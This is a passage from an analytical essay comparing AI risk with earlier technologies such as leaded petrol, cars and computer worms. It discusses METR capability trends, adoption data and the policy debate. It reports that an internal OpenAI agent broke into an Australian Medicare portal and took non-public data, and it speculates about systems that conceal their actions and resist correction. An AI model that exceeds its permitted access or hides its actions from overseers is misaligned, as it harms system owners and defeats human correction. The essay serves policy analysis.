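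Researchers knew by the 1950s which parts of a car killed people, and new cars had seat belts from 1968, but no US state made adults wear them until 1984. Collisions, electrical fires and computer worms were obvious from the start, so nearly all of the delay came from finding remedies and getting people to adopt them.

Leaded petrol is the only case in the table where most of the delay came before anyone had good evidence of the harm. Clair Patterson published his evidence in 1965, 39 years after sales resumed, and the phase-out began eight years later. The delay divides this way only if we ignore the people who predicted the harm in 1925.

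Better monitoring of AI would therefore help most with harms like those from lead, and less with dangers that everyone can see but nobody has the authority or incentive to remove.

### How fast is AI spreading?

People have taken up AI far faster than they took up electricity. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, less than four years after the company released ChatGPT. Electricity spread slowly enough that the wiring code, which came fifteen years after Edison's first New York station, still preceded most of the wiring. It is already too late to write the rules for chatbots before most of the public has tried one.

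AI is also changing while people adopt it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted as the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

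The trend is better established than the task lengths themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the task lengths could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

It is less clear how far the trend applies to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. METR itself found weaker results on tasks where success is hard to check. Its staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, according to Newsroom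 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon do a researcher's whole job, but weaker reasons to expect fewer accidents and attacks. Breaking into a badly protected website requires little of the judgement that models lack, and a program can check immediately whether the attack worked.

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Census figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, show that 25.0% of American workplaces use AI and another 28.2% expect to within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, the share using AI is above 60%. Earlier figures are not comparable because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover any business function. The survey also counts a shop that uses a chatbot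 to write advertisements the same as a firm that lets an AI agent make payments.

Slow adoption by businesses gives regulators time to deal with the harms that businesses would cause. But it gave Australia no time in June 2026, because the system that caused the trouble was not yet a product.

### Ninety-two days in Australia

Early on 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent did not have the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

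OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after that email was sent. Detection therefore took up to 54 of the 92 days, and passing on the news took the other 38.

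92 days is very quick compared with the times in the table, and the damage was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. But METR's measure would have grown by about 80% in that time, and a more harmful intrusion might have done its damage before a review. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

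ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a further case on 2 October. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, and they are the kind of precursor to accidents that aviation learns from. The cases are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave elsewhere, since a company that looked less hard or published less would appear safer.

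The Australian government responded about seven weeks after the Prime Minister disclosed the breach. It plans legislation in 2027 and, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), a dedicated safety regulator. It also accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. The title of Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) overstates the recommendation the article quotes, which is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Australia was slightly faster than Congress after the *Moselle* by the looser rule, but has not yet adapted by the stricter one.

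The European Union wrote its rules earlier and then postponed some of them. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since July moved that date to December 2027, and the date for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. The Commission argued that firms did not yet have the technical standards they needed. This is a serious argument, since the 1838 steamboat act showed the problem with requiring inspections without giving inspectors a standard to apply. But METR's measure would double more than four times in the 16 months of the first postponement.

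### Can resilience come soon enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption persuaded the journalist Derek Thompson on jobs but not on safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts that new technologies are normally dangerous at first, until regulation catches up, as American coal mining and meatpacking were. But he worries that AI could learn to improve itself, whereas cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He also cites cyberattacks, biological weapons and abilities that surprise even a model's developers, and concludes that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action.

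In a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, who do not have to wait for any organisation to change how it works. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

They object to extraordinary action because it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens companies rather than attackers, and often bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They also doubt it would work, because AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Keeping those abilities out of circulation would mean licensing models and perhaps restricting research, with no obvious limit to the restrictions.

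They would rather spend the effort on resilience. They want experts to use AI to search for weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids, and want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Those tools were free to everyone, and defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems.

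Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in any of this. They found no concrete federal action even on measures both camps agree on, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame a political system with too many veto points, which makes a single presidential order tempting by comparison.

That admission weakens their case more than they acknowledge, because if governments are bad at the slow work of building resilience, recommending it does not make anyone safer by the time an attack comes. Resilience to computer worms, one of their examples of success, took 16 years to build, as the table shows. Most of the organisations they want to protect have far less money and expertise than Microsoft had.

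Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a restriction which gains only a few months cannot be the main defence. But a few months can help defenders a lot if they use the time. Many victims of the Blaster worm had not installed a patch that Microsoft had already published. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders a head start, so the two sides are closer on short delays than on permanent controls. Thompson has not said exactly which restrictions he wants, so it is hard to tell how far apart the two sides remain.

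### When gradual damage ends suddenly

Both sides of that exchange worry mainly about attacks and sudden leaps in ability. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that slow, familiar harms could also end in catastrophe. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" risk, in which a very powerful system causes an abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions interact and weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

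The overloaded power lines described in the section on electricity are a similar case. Someone watching only for blackouts would have seen no difference between a network with enough spare capacity and one without it until a line failed.

If Kasirzadeh is right, harms that begin small and visible are less reassuring than they seem. Fraud, false news stories and cyberattacks might each look tolerable but together use up a society's spare capacity. That would weaken resilience, the defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because a government busy with one emergency after another has less time to prepare for the next.

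Kasirzadeh's argument shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical thresholds, and without them almost any run of bad news could count as support. Societies also often grow stronger after small shocks, as airlines did after crashes. To tell whether AI's harms are weakening institutions or strengthening them, researchers would have to measure recovery directly, for example by checking whether hospitals take longer to restore their systems after each cyberattack.

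### Which conditions for learning does AI meet?

AI developers have better records than most of the industries in the table had. OpenAI could search billions of past runs for misbehaviour, whereas no national survey measured lead in American children's blood for half a century. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also correct it for every user at once, which no car maker could do. Downloadable models lack this advantage because nobody can recall the copies.

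AI incidents mostly don't get the kind of independent investigation that the NTSB carries out after air crashes. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from the company whose agent had caused it, and the government released its review's recommendations but not its findings. If Australia creates a regulator with the power to demand records, that would fix part of the problem.

The incentives are mixed because OpenAI suffered embarrassment and may face new laws, but the agency had to repair the portal. Because more than a billion people use AI, researchers will also find it harder to compare users with non-users, the same difficulty that delayed the case against lead.

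Small AI failures are already common, but nobody knows whether they resemble the serious ones. The factory deaths of 1924 were a poor guide to the danger of exhaust. In the Australian case, the agent broke in, OpenAI later found the record, and people repaired the weakness. That sequence depends on the agent leaving an accurate record and not resisting correction. A more capable system that concealed its actions could leave no accurate record and resist correction, and people cannot judge how likely that is from the incidents they managed to detect.
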